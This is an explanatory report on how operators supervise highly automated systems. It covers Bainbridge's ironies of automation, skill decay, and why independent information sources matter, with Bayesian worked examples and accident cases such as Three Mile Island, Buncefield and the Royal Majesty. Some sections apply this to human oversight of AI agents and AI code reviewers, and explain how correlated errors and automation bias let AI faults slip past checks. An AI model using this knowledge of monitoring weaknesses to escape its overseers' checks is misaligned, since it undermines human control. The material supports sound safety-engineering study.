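# Independent information and retained skill for operators of highly automated systems

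## The operator's job when a system runs itself

Most large industrial processes run under automatic control nearly all the time, and a person stays on duty in case the control fails. Airliners, ships' bridges and power-grid control rooms work the same way, as do offices where people have more recently begun supervising AI systems. These operators must still be able to tell when something is wrong and then do the job themselves. Long stretches of smooth running tend to weaken both abilities.

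*Process Controls*, a US Department of Energy training handbook for people who run nuclear facilities, explains automatic control with a simple example, a water tank. A sensor measures the water level and sends it to a controller. The controller compares that level with the one an operator chose beforehand (the setpoint), calculates how far the supply valve should open to correct the difference, and moves the valve. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. No one has to intervene while the process stays in its normal range.

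An operator sits in a control room, in front of a screen that shows the level as measured by the same sensor that the controller uses. The operator also has a switch between automatic and manual control and a knob that sets the valve by hand. According to the handbook, the operator is there because automatic control relieves nobody of responsibility for the plant, and because the operator must be able to run the process manually if automatic control fails.

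In this report, "the system" means the machine or software that normally does the work, which for the tank is the sensor, the controller and the valve. The operator is the person responsible for watching the system and stepping in when it fails, such as a pilot with the autopilot engaged or an engineer who reviews code that an AI agent wrote. Takeover is the moment when the operator replaces the system in controlling the process or making the decision. The tank's operator takes over by turning a switch. If the manual and automatic settings differ and the operator doesn't match them first, turning the switch jolts the valve and can send the level swinging.

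Operators at real plants have had jobs like the tank example. At an ENEOS Materials chemical plant, they used to adjust two valves about every fifteen minutes to hold the level in a purification tower steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. That is around thirty rounds of adjustment in an eight-hour shift, and each one gave them practice in reading the tower and predicting its response. The company then gave the job to an AI controller. Similar controllers at a Saudi gas plant cut steam and amine use by 10–15%, and operators there report far fewer manual interventions, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*. These are early results in a trade magazine, but there is no need to dispute them here, because better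 controllers leave operators with less to do.

### Noticing, judging, taking over

When a system fails, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and take over. Each task requires a different mix of current information about the process, long-term knowledge of how it behaves, and practised skill.

To notice a problem, the operator needs a current reading and some idea of what it should be. For the tank, the expected reading is a single number. In batch production, conditions have to follow a set course over time, so the operator must know the whole course. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that this takes special training or displays.

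A controller that is working well can also hide trouble. Suppose the tank springs a leak. The controller opens the supply valve further, the level stays at the setpoint, and the screen looks normal. The level begins to fall only when the valve is fully open and can no longer keep up, and by then the leak is serious. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that shares Bainbridge's title, describes a very similar case on a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to San Francisco. One of the four engines lost power at 41,000 feet, and the autopilot held course by steering harder and harder against the uneven thrust. When it reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a steep spiralling dive before the crew regained control with seconds to spare.

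Judging means working out which fault is causing the symptom. A falling level might mean a leak, a jammed valve, low supply pressure or a bad sensor, and these need different responses. The operator needs enough current information to tell them apart, and must know the plant well enough to think of them at all. Judging is most of cognitive skill, which here means the ability to keep track of the process, diagnose faults and choose what to do.

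An operator who takes over also needs manual control skill, the trained ability to steer a process by hand with the right size and timing of action. Water takes time to respond to a valve, so someone new to the tank opens the valve, sees little change, opens it more, and overshoots, then overshoots the other way. An experienced operator predicts the response, adjusts the valve, and then leaves it alone. Bainbridge cites studies of process operators in which experienced operators made very few moves and brought the process smoothly to its new level, while with inexperienced operators it oscillated around the target.

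Strauch describes the same oscillation in a cruise ship accident. The captain and staff captain had entered the wrong sea state into the ship's automated navigation system and had raised its steering limit to silence alarms. They then handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. As the ship's turns grew, the mate disengaged the system and steered by hand, which made the swings larger still. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people aboard were injured. The mate did not know what settings the captain had chosen, so it is hard to say how much of this was a matter of skill. Strauch picked these accidents because they fit Bainbridge's argument, so they cannot test it.

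### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, published "Ironies of Automation" four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators had found operator error among the causes, and Strauch recalls that managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for operators to be taken out of such systems altogether. Bainbridge argued that automation could make the problems with operators bigger. She called these results ironies, meaning outcomes directly opposite to what one would expect.

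A designer who thinks of people as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves operators the tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. Bainbridge observed that these can be an arbitrary collection, with little thought given to supporting the operator. A prominent one is handling abnormal conditions, because nobody can write rules in advance for events that nobody foresaw. Designers are fallible too, and their errors can be a major source of operating trouble.

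Automation also removes the daily work that used to prepare people for those leftover tasks. Physical skills deteriorate without use, starting with refinements such as knowing how far and when to turn a valve for a given error. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen "may now be an inexperienced one". Operators' knowledge of the plant also declines. People recall best what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens, so they don't retain classroom teaching without practical exercises. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the early 1980s depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The paper gives no rates for these losses, and measurements of skill loss came from later experiments.

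These losses compound when the operator takes over. An operator who is out of practice moves the valve, the level swings, and the operator can't easily tell whether the fault or a misjudged adjustment caused the swing. Each correction adds to the workload while the original fault remains. The process probably also needs unusual handling, since something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that an operator taking over should be more skilled and less busy than average, but is likely to be less skilled and busier.

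Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, identify an assumption that Bainbridge did not address explicitly, which is that a machine can replace a person in one task without changing anything else. This is true only when the parts of the work do not interact. At the tank they do, because operating the valve by hand also gave the operator a reason to check the level every few minutes.

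The operator still has to monitor the system. A plant's owner installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge saw two difficulties in this, the first of which is attention. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of watch-keeping from around 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. That is a strong conclusion to draw from laboratory work, though the argument would still hold if attention only drifted. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

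The other difficulty would remain even if the operator's attention were perfect. A computer may weigh more variables than a person can, and faster, so the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the owner brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, it is unclear what standard the operator should use. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". The phrase is too strong for the simple tank, where anyone who can see the water can tell whether the level is right. It fits the ENEOS tower better, because the controller there balances level against heat recovery and product quality, and a valve setting that looks odd may be the best one available.

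Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in operator training. Frequent alarms keep operators in practice as a side effect, so when a plant runs for a year without trouble, whatever skill they need has to come from deliberate training. Yet spending on training looks least urgent in these systems. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a better automated checker lowers the value of human skill for as long as the checker works, so an organisation minimising its costs can rationally keep less of that skill in reserve.

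Bainbridge noted that the argument does not apply to every automated plant. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down so that the operator never has to take control in a hurry. For example, the valve on a tank that only supplies washing water can close automatically and stay closed until a technician arrives. If a failure unfolds within seconds, no person can respond in time, so the response must be automatic and reliable. Where engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the process. The difficulty is greatest when somebody must keep the process going through a failure and has enough time to make a difference, as with an aircraft in flight.

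### Two sources of knowledge

An operator's knowledge of the plant comes from two sources. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) call what the display shows at a given moment "explicit knowledge" and what the operator already knows about how the plant behaves "mental model knowledge". In their example, a driver passes a 25 sign and then reads 40 miles per hour on the speedometer. To take this as a warning, the driver must also know that speeding can bring a ticket. Similarly, the tank's display might show a falling level and a fully open supply valve. To conclude that water is escaping somewhere or never arriving, the operator needs both those readings and the knowledge that an open valve should raise the level.

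Either source can fail while the other is sound. Suppose the tank's sensor sticks at the setpoint. The controller detects no error and leaves the valve where it is. If less water then leaves the tank, the real level rises while the screen still shows the setpoint. An operator with thirty years' experience sees the same normal reading as a trainee. Moses and Shamo formalize this by writing the state of the world at an instant as a triple $(s_e, s_h, s_a)$, for the environment, the human and the automation, where $s_h$ contains all the information the human has at that instant. The human can tell two situations apart only if $s_h$ differs between them. With a stuck sensor and no other clue, $s_h$ is the same whether the level is steady or rising, so even an expert can't tell which is happening.

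An independent source of information would help, because it does not share the part that failed and so can stay correct when the system is wrong. One example is a glass tube on the side of the tank, in which the water stands at its true height. A second screen that repeats the sensor's reading is not independent, so both screens can agree and be wrong. When one fault disables or corrupts several supposedly separate channels at once, engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is also easy to confuse independent sources with raw data, meaning measurements that reach the operator before the system has interpreted them. The level on the tank's screen is raw data, but it is still wrong when the sensor sticks. How far a second source lowers the probability of an undetected fault depends on what it shares with the first.

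The opposite case, in which operators had good information but lacked the knowledge to interpret it, occurred near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. A petroleum pipeline ruptured there, and alarms reached the control centre in Edmonton, Canada, almost at once. According to Strauch, the operators believed for more than 17 hours that the alarms came from a column separation, a break in the flow that can form where a pipeline rises and falls with the land. The remedy for a column separation is more pressure, so they ran the pumps twice, for nearly an hour and a half in total, and forced more oil out through the rupture. They called in supervisors, who agreed with the wrong diagnosis. A report from someone at the site corrected it only after more than 800,000 gallons had spilled. More alarms of the same kind would have helped little, because the operators already had an explanation for the ones they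 were getting.

Operators also need a current mental picture of the plant, which no instrument can supply on demand. Bainbridge noted that operators running a plant by hand carry in their heads the results of their recent predictions and decisions about it, and that this picture takes time to build. They would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has just responded to an alarm has not had that time. Researchers call the result the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been watching rather than controlling are slower and worse at detecting problems and taking over. It can affect even a fully trained operator with good instruments.

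The same distinctions apply when the system is an AI model. In Gan and Gan's main example, staff review changes to an important piece of software with the help of an automated analysis service, and one day the service is unavailable. Gan and Gan distinguish between the reviewer who has not followed the current situation, the reviewer who defers to the tool, and the reviewer whose competence has deteriorated. Deferring to the tool is automation bias, which covers both following a system's wrong advice and missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The related problem of automation complacency is checking a reliable system less often than its possible failures warrant. Deteriorated competence is skill decay, the loss of a trained ability while it goes unused. Skill decay can stay hidden for as long as the tool works, because it is revealed by unaided performance, which is how well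 the person does the task without the system's help.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends Bainbridge's irony to people who oversee AI agents, and adds a case that was rare in the plants of 1983. Those plants could draw on former manual operators, whose skills could decay. Someone who has always done a task through an agent may never have acquired the skill that oversight requires.

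## Why a check needs information the system did not produce

A stuck sensor in the water tank misleads the controller and the screen alike, so comparing the two tells the operator nothing.

Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, states as a general rule in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that people can monitor an automated system only if the information they use is independent of it. She allows a few exceptions, such as a system that stops altogether. The rule does not cover how useful a second source is, which depends on how often that source errs and whether it errs at the same time as the system.

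### One, two and three readings

An operator can detect some faults from a sensor's own readings. If the reported level in a tank drops instantly to zero or exceeds the tank's height, the operator knows something is wrong without checking a second instrument. But when a sensor is stuck at a believable level, its readings don't reveal the fault.

The operator can compare the level in the glass tube with the level on the screen. If they differ, at least one is wrong, but the operator can't tell which, since the tube may have clogged. If a third instrument, such as a pressure gauge at the bottom, agrees with one of them, the operator can conclude that the other is wrong, provided that only one instrument has failed. If sediment has blocked both the tube and the pressure gauge, their wrong readings can agree and lead the operator to reject the correct level on the screen.

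Operators can also check a reading against their knowledge of how the plant works. If the flow meters show more water entering the tank than leaving it, the level should rise. A steady level reading then means the sensor has stuck, a flow meter is wrong, or the tank is leaking, and the operator still has to find out which.

### What a "normal" reading is worth

Suppose the level on the screen is wrong at 1 check in 1,000. (The figures in this example are invented.) The system has a status display that lights up when it detects a fault in itself. It detects little besides broken wires and impossible values, so the display shows only 10% of faults. The display also lights up at 0.1% of the checks where nothing is wrong.

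At the next check the light is off. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a fault after a piece of evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{fault}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{no fault}\mid\text{evidence})}=\frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{no fault})}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{fault})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{no fault})}$$

Before the check, the odds of a fault are 1 to 999. The light stays off in 90% of faulty cases and 99.9% of sound ones, so when it is off, the odds shrink by a factor of only 0.9/0.999, and the chance of a fault falls from 0.100% to 0.090%. The operator has learned almost nothing, however reassuring a dark warning light may feel. The light is quite informative when it comes on, raising the chance of a fault to about 9%, but it comes on in only 10% of faulty cases.

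Suppose the operator now has an independent gauge, a float with its own scale, and treats any difference between the float and the screen above a set margin as an alarm. The float is crude and bobs about, so it raises a false alarm in 5% of checks when there is no fault, but it detects 90% of faults. If the float and the screen agree, the chance of a fault drops to about 0.01%, roughly a tenth of its previous value. If they disagree, the odds of a fault rise by a factor of 0.90/0.05, or 18, and the chance becomes 1.8%. The float is therefore far better than the status display at ruling out a fault, but worse at confirming one.

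A chance of 1.8% may look low for an instrument that catches nine faults in ten. The reason is that sound readings vastly outnumber faulty ones, so even a small share of them produces many false alarms. More instruments can sort the real alarms from the false. Suppose the operator goes on to read a pressure gauge and then a scale that weighs the tank, each as good as the float and each with errors of its own. Out of a million checks:

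| Instruments that dispute the screen | Faulty readings | Sound readings | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None consulted yet | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Float | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Float and pressure gauge | 810 | 2,498 | 24% |
| Float, pressure gauge and scale | 729 | 125 | 85% |

An operator who waits for all three instruments to disagree with the screen before acting will miss more than a quarter of the faults, as the column of faulty readings shows. If the float disagrees with the screen but the pressure gauge matches it, the chance of a fault is about 0.19%, still nearly double the starting chance, which is a reason to check again soon.

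All this assumes that the instruments' errors are independent. If the pressure gauge were replaced with a second dial driven by the same float, the dial would disagree with the screen whenever the float did, whether or not there was a fault. The dial would add no information, so the chance of a fault would stay at 1.8%. An operator who mistook the dial for an independent instrument would believe the chance was 24%.

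Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses it mathematically for people who get advice from an AI. In the paper's example, a physician who has seen a test result doesn't realise that the AI's recommendation already takes it into account, and so counts the result twice. In the paper's model, a person who reasons this way can make worse decisions with accurate but overlapping advice than with no advice.

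Some laboratory evidence suggests that people have this tendency. *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making* (Sorkin, 2002) reports experiments in which people used estimates from simulated teammates to help judge whether a noisy display contained a signal. They gave slightly too much weight to groups whose members agreed, even when those groups provided no more information than groups that agreed less. The members of the agreeing groups were also individually more accurate, so agreement may not explain the whole effect.

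### Partly correlated errors

Most pairs of sources are only partly independent. Working out how useful such a pair is requires a measure of how well each source tells faulty cases from sound ones. The usual measure is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". If a source rates how suspicious each case looks, its ratings of sound cases scatter around one average and its ratings of faulty cases around a higher one. The value of d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. A source with a d′ of 0 is useless because its average rating is the same for both kinds of case.

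People can change their threshold for raising an alarm without getting any better at the task. In one of Gan and Gan's illustrations, reviewers who have lost their automated checker catch 21.5% of errors if they accept false alarms on 5% of sound cases, and 50.6% if they accept them on 20%. Their ability to tell errors from sound cases, measured by d′, is about 0.86 both times.

Take two sources with the same d′ and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Only the errors count here. Two good gauges should rise together when the water rises. Adding their ratings doubles the distance between the averages, to 2d′. The variance of the scatter goes from 1 to 2(1+ρ), because errors that coincide don't cancel out. Dividing the squared distance by the variance gives

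$$d'^{\,2}_{\text{combined}}=\frac{(2d')^2}{2(1+\rho)}=\frac{2d'^{\,2}}{1+\rho}$$

If each source has a d′ of 1.5, the pair reaches 2.12 when ρ is 0, but only 1.58 when ρ is 0.8. With false alarms held at 5%, one source alone detects 44% of faults, the independent pair detects 68%, and the correlated pair detects 47%.

Adding more sources of the same kind helps little. Sorkin gives a general formula for the square of the combined d′, which for m equally good sources reduces to md′²/(1+ρ(m−1)). When ρ is 0.8, even an unlimited number of sources would reach a combined d′ of only 1.68, well below that of two independent sources.

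These figures are upper limits because they assume that someone combines the sources perfectly. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley (2020) tested people working with a very good automated aid (d′ = 3). Their joint performance was close to that of the least efficient strategies McCarley considered, apparently because they used the aid too little. Pairs of people combined their judgements considerably better.

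Much earlier, Robert Sorkin and David Woods had brought this kind of analysis to control rooms and flight decks in *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985). They modelled an automated alarm and a human who both watch noisy channels with partly correlated errors. When the alarm goes off, the human examines the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best detection and false-alarm rates for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this is not the best threshold for the alarm and human together, and that their joint performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the way the human monitors. They concluded that designers could gain a lot by taking the operator's workload into account.

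Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested this with people who watched for abnormal states alongside an automated alarm while also doing a tracking task. The more the person's information depended on the same data as the alarm's, the lower the joint sensitivity of person and alarm. The alarm's benefits also did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the overlap was large, which Elvers and Elrif thought was closer to real working conditions.

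### Why errors coincide

The most obvious reason is that a single cause can make both the system and its check fail. Suppose each of two level sensors fails at 1 check in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, they fail together at one check in a million. But if one failure in ten comes from something that affects both, such as a power cut or a technician who calibrates both with the same faulty instrument, they fail together at about 1 check in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Better sensors would barely change this unless they also resisted the shared cause.

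Leveson's lecture notes *Basic Design for Safety Principles* (2006) distinguish common-cause failures from common-mode failures, in which components fail in the same way but possibly for different reasons. For example, two sensors might both stick, one because of rust and the other because of a bent arm. If both stick at once, the operator is misled just as much as if they had failed from a common cause, but two separate causes are much less likely to coincide.

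Errors can also coincide when no part is shared, because some cases are hard for everybody. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets this out for software, using a model from the 1980s. Let b be the chance that a program's builder makes an error in a given case, and t the chance that a tester then misses it. Across all cases,

$$P(\text{error escapes})=\bar b\,\bar t+\operatorname{Cov}(b,t)$$

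where the bars denote averages and the covariance is positive if builder and tester tend to struggle with the same cases. To see how much this matters, suppose nine cases in ten are easy and both go wrong on 1% of them, while on the hard tenth both go wrong 30% of the time. Each then fails on 3.9% of cases overall. Multiplying these averages suggests that 0.15% of cases will end in an undetected error. The true figure is 0.91%, six times higher.

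In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separate programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated.

Hard cases also make it difficult for people to check a good system. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm (2026)* examined how well people spot false matches made by commercial face-recognition programs. The programs made fewer errors with stricter settings, but reviewers had more trouble detecting those that remained. This may be because stricter settings remove the false matches that a person would have spotted anyway. Human review was still worthwhile because it caught a significant share of the errors.

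So the accuracy of a second source is not enough to establish its value. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals directly measure how often a clinician and an AI model are wrong about the same patients. In their hypothetical example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but the hospital finds 1.5%, about twice as many. Showing that errors are unrelated also takes a lot of data. A pair with independent errors would pass the test they suggest in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

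The order of work matters too. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a language model and a clinician both proposed diagnoses. The model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, but in 3% when it answered first. The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample was only 58 cases and the analysis came after the trial. Even so, a checker who has already seen the answer is a less independent source than one who hasn't. Ghanem makes the same point about a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view.

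### Grades of independence

Whether a source is independent depends on which fault the operator is worried about. Suppose the tank's sensor measures the level by timing an echo off the water's surface. The table lists second sources in order, from the one that shares the most with this sensor to the one that shares the least.

| Second source | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
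| Another screen with the same software | A broken screen | Software errors, sensor faults |
| A dial wired directly to the sensor | Frozen or faulty software | A stuck sensor |
| A second echo sensor | One sensor sticking on its own | Foam on the water, which misleads both |
| A pressure gauge | Foam on the water | A setpoint that is wrong for the job |
| A check of how much water the users need | A setpoint that is wrong for the job | A mistake about what the users need |

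Bainbridge thought it sensible to show the main process information on dials wired directly to the sensors and leave the finer detail to software displays. An operator who has come to rely on computer displays is in trouble if they go blank in an emergency. A display that freezes is more dangerous, because the old values stay on the screen and look current.

A second echo sensor protects against random breakdowns, but only weakly against design mistakes. Leveson observes that a device and its monitor can share the same wrong assumption. If the engineers never thought of foam, they had no reason to choose a different kind of sensor for the check. The monitor may also need access to the data it checks, which creates a new way to corrupt that data.

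The last row of the table concerns the standard of correctness, meaning what a check compares the result with. If somebody has typed in the wrong setpoint, every instrument can report the level accurately while the tank holds too little water. Software review has the same problem. *The Specification as Quality Gate (2026)* considers an AI model that reviews another AI's code without a written statement of what the code is for. The reviewer has only the code, so it can check whether the code is consistent with itself but not whether it does what somebody wanted. If both models come from the same family, the chance that both miss an error approaches the chance that a single model misses it.

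Ghanem similarly grades what AI models share, from training data and the underlying model, through tools and verification methods, to the standard of correctness. Buying the checker from a different company removes only part of the overlap, because two companies may train on much the same public data. A mathematical proof or a fixed rule-based test works differently from a trained model, so it can catch the model's errors, but only the kinds it covers. It can't show that the specification itself is wrong.

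### Checking decisions that exceed human judgement

Bainbridge described checking a computer that makes better decisions than its operator as an "impossible task". The operator lacks a standard for judging whether the computer's decisions are correct. More gauges would not provide one, because they would show what the computer did to the plant, not what it should have done.

"Impossible" is too strong. The operator cannot tell whether each decision was the best one available, but can recognise many bad decisions without knowing the best one.

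An operator of the AI-controlled purification tower at the ENEOS plant who can't calculate the ideal valve setting can still check outcomes by measuring the product's purity and the steam used over a week. Checking a result is often much easier than producing it. For example, almost no one can factor a very large number by hand, but anyone patient enough can multiply two proposed factors to check them. However, outcomes arrive late and depend partly on luck. Comparing several weeks can average out the luck, but it doesn't help with a decision that could wreck the tower within hours.

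The operator needs limits for such decisions. The pressure a vessel can withstand depends on its construction, and the controller cannot change it. The operator can therefore stop the controller at that pressure without understanding why the pressure was rising.

Plausibility checks are similar. The tower cannot give out more heat than goes into it, and a tank cannot fill while its supply valve is shut and nothing else feeds it. If the displayed numbers contradict either of these limits, at least one of them is wrong, regardless of the controller's objective.

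All of these checks miss a decision that stays within limits and makes physical sense but is somewhat worse than it should be. They also miss harm that takes years to appear. For these cases, Bainbridge proposes that the computer decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. An operator who disagrees with a decision can then trace the steps and find the point of disagreement. An owner who bought the computer because it makes better decisions may not want to give up any of that advantage, and then has to accept that nobody on site can check its subtler decisions.

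### The cost of false alarms

A poor second source can annoy operators more than it informs them. The float gauge in the earlier example catches 90% of faults, but more than 98% of its alarms are false. If the operator compares it with the screen every fifteen minutes, the comparison will produce about five false alarms a day, while a real fault occurs about once every ten days. Operators who get so many false alarms may start to respond slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

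Real systems have this problem too. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, note that well over half the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of possible collisions. In their reading, Sorkin and Woods showed that a human with an alarm may outperform a human alone only if false alarms are relatively rare.

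The float's value depends on what the operator does when it disagrees with the screen. There are about 56 alarms for every real fault it finds. If the operator can walk over and look into the tank in two minutes, that means just under two hours of checking per fault. This is worthwhile if an overflow would flood the building, but not if it would only wet the floor. In general, checking every alarm is worthwhile if missing a fault would be more than 56 times as bad as having to make one check. If the only possible response were to stop production for a day, acting on the float alone would rarely make sense.

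The reply to the objection is strongest where a follow-up check is easy. Leveson reports that most operators try to verify an alarm if they have time, and recommends giving them a quick and accurate way to do it. They should also be able to test the alarm itself, as one tests a smoke detector by pressing a button. This is harder with computer alarms and usually takes extra hardware or information that doesn't come through the computer.

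Missed faults also cause problems, and there is some evidence that they can be worse than false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a traffic display for possible collisions, with help from an automatic alert that was right 75% of the time. In one experiment, half of the alert's errors were misses and half were false alarms. In another, there were four false alarms for every miss. The pilots complied less with the alert that gave more false alarms, but they detected possible collisions more accurately with it and did better at the joystick task.

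That result favours accepting extra false alarms, but only up to a point. About half the aircraft in these experiments were on a collision course, so even the alert with more false alarms was right in 42 of its 58 warnings. The float is right in only about one of every 56, and operators may not keep walking to the tank when so few warnings are right.

One way to reduce false alarms is to sound the alarm only when the float and the pressure gauge both differ from the screen. False alarms then drop from about five a day to one every four days, and the pair still catches 81% of faults. This improvement depends entirely on the two instruments' errors being independent.

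## How independent information is lost, and how design protects it

A second source of information doesn't help an operator if it is connected to the wrong thing, is out of action, or nobody has the job of comparing it with the first. Official accident investigations describe several such failures. Investigators know how each accident ended, so the missed evidence looks more obvious in their reports than it did at the time. But they can usually establish from logs and recorders what the operators' screens showed and what else the operators could have known.

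### The indicator shows the command

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve opened to let steam out, as it should, but failed to close when the pressure fell. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped through the open valve for over two hours.

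The light was a safety improvement, added, according to the President's Commission, after the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. A command is easy to display because it already exists as an electrical signal, but showing the valve's actual position requires a sensor on the valve, exposed to heat and steam.

There was other evidence that the valve was open. The plant's procedures treated a temperature of 200°F in the valve's drain pipe as a sign of an open valve, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But a leak had kept the pipe hot for some time, so the operators were used to readings just under 200°F, and the shift supervisor attributed the higher reading to heat left over from the valve's normal opening. Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled water at the bottom of the reactor building, but it was one of more than a hundred alarms in the early stages. The printer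 that listed the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind, and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel.

A second reading seemed to confirm the light. The operators judged how much water the cooling system held by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to it. That normally works, but the open valve was at the top of the tank, and steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. Fearing that the system would overfill, the operators cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that the reactor core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if they had left the supply alone. The light and the level gauge were separate instruments, but both were indirect, and the same stuck valve made both misleading.

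The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) afterwards called on plants to show the position of such valves in the control room, in its *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. Sound is one way to detect an open valve, because steam flowing through it is far louder than the background noise around a tightly shut one. EPRI, the research institute of the US power industry, evaluated microphone-like sensors that attach to the outside of the valve or a nearby pipe. These sensors respond to the escaping steam, which is what the operators need to know about, whatever the command circuit is doing.

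### The backup does not work

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, with petrol. At 03:05 the tank's level gauge stuck, so the reading on the control-room screen stopped rising while the tank kept filling. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the UK regulators' account of the accident, the tank's three high-level alarms all relied on that gauge, so none of them sounded.

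The tank also had a high-level switch with its own sensor, which should have sounded a final alarm and closed the pipeline valves, but it did neither. Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 05:37, and the vapour exploded just after 06:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people and started a fire that burned for five days.

The switch was an independent source of information, but it was not working. It had a test lever that had to be padlocked in its working position after a test, which the manufacturer had not made clear. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off, so after a test the lever could drop to a position that disabled the switch.

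Engineers usually deal with hidden failures by testing. If a switch breaks once every ten years on average and a technician tests it once a year, it stays broken for about six months before a test reveals the fault, so it is out of action about 5% of the time. Monthly tests would reduce this to about 0.4%. But the calculation assumes that a test leaves the switch working. At Buncefield the test itself could disable the switch, so more frequent testing would have achieved nothing. The manufacturer later added a pin that keeps the lever up even without a padlock. This is better than a warning in the manual because it doesn't depend on anyone reading it.

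A flow reading could have exposed the stuck gauge, but the supervisors had none for this pipeline, which other people controlled from elsewhere. The pipeline was delivering 550 cubic metres an hour until a late increase that nobody told the supervisors about. At the earlier rate, if no road tankers were drawing from the tank, it should have gained nearly 1,400 cubic metres between 03:05 and 05:37, almost a quarter of its capacity. Later versions of the gauging software could sound an alarm when the level did not match the filling data.

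The gauge had already stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault. The Competent Authority found that the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was so often out of action. No manager looked at the two problems together. The supervisors' screen also showed a red emergency stop button, which nobody had ever connected to the valves.

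The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* called for high-integrity systems to keep fuel in its tanks. These systems would help only if the people who install and test them know what keeps them working.

### Nobody compares the two sources

In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard were hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) puts the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

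Less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its GPS antenna came apart. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the present position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed. This method does not account for wind and current, which pushed the ship sideways at about half a knot for a day and a half.

The receiver did give warnings. It chirped for one second and displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small characters, but it was in the chart room, behind the officers' main console. It also marked its data as invalid. The autopilot came from another manufacturer, whose engineers had expected a failed receiver to send blank fields, so they had not programmed the autopilot to read the marker. The installer had also left the receiver's connection for a loud external alarm unused.

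The officers relied on a different alarm, which compared the receiver's position with one that the autopilot calculated by its own dead reckoning. This check was independent as long as the receiver used satellite data. After the cable parted in mid-voyage, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, and the NTSB found that they therefore stayed practically identical and the alarm could not sound. Nothing on the console changed when the check lost its independence. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the captain required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with the screen.

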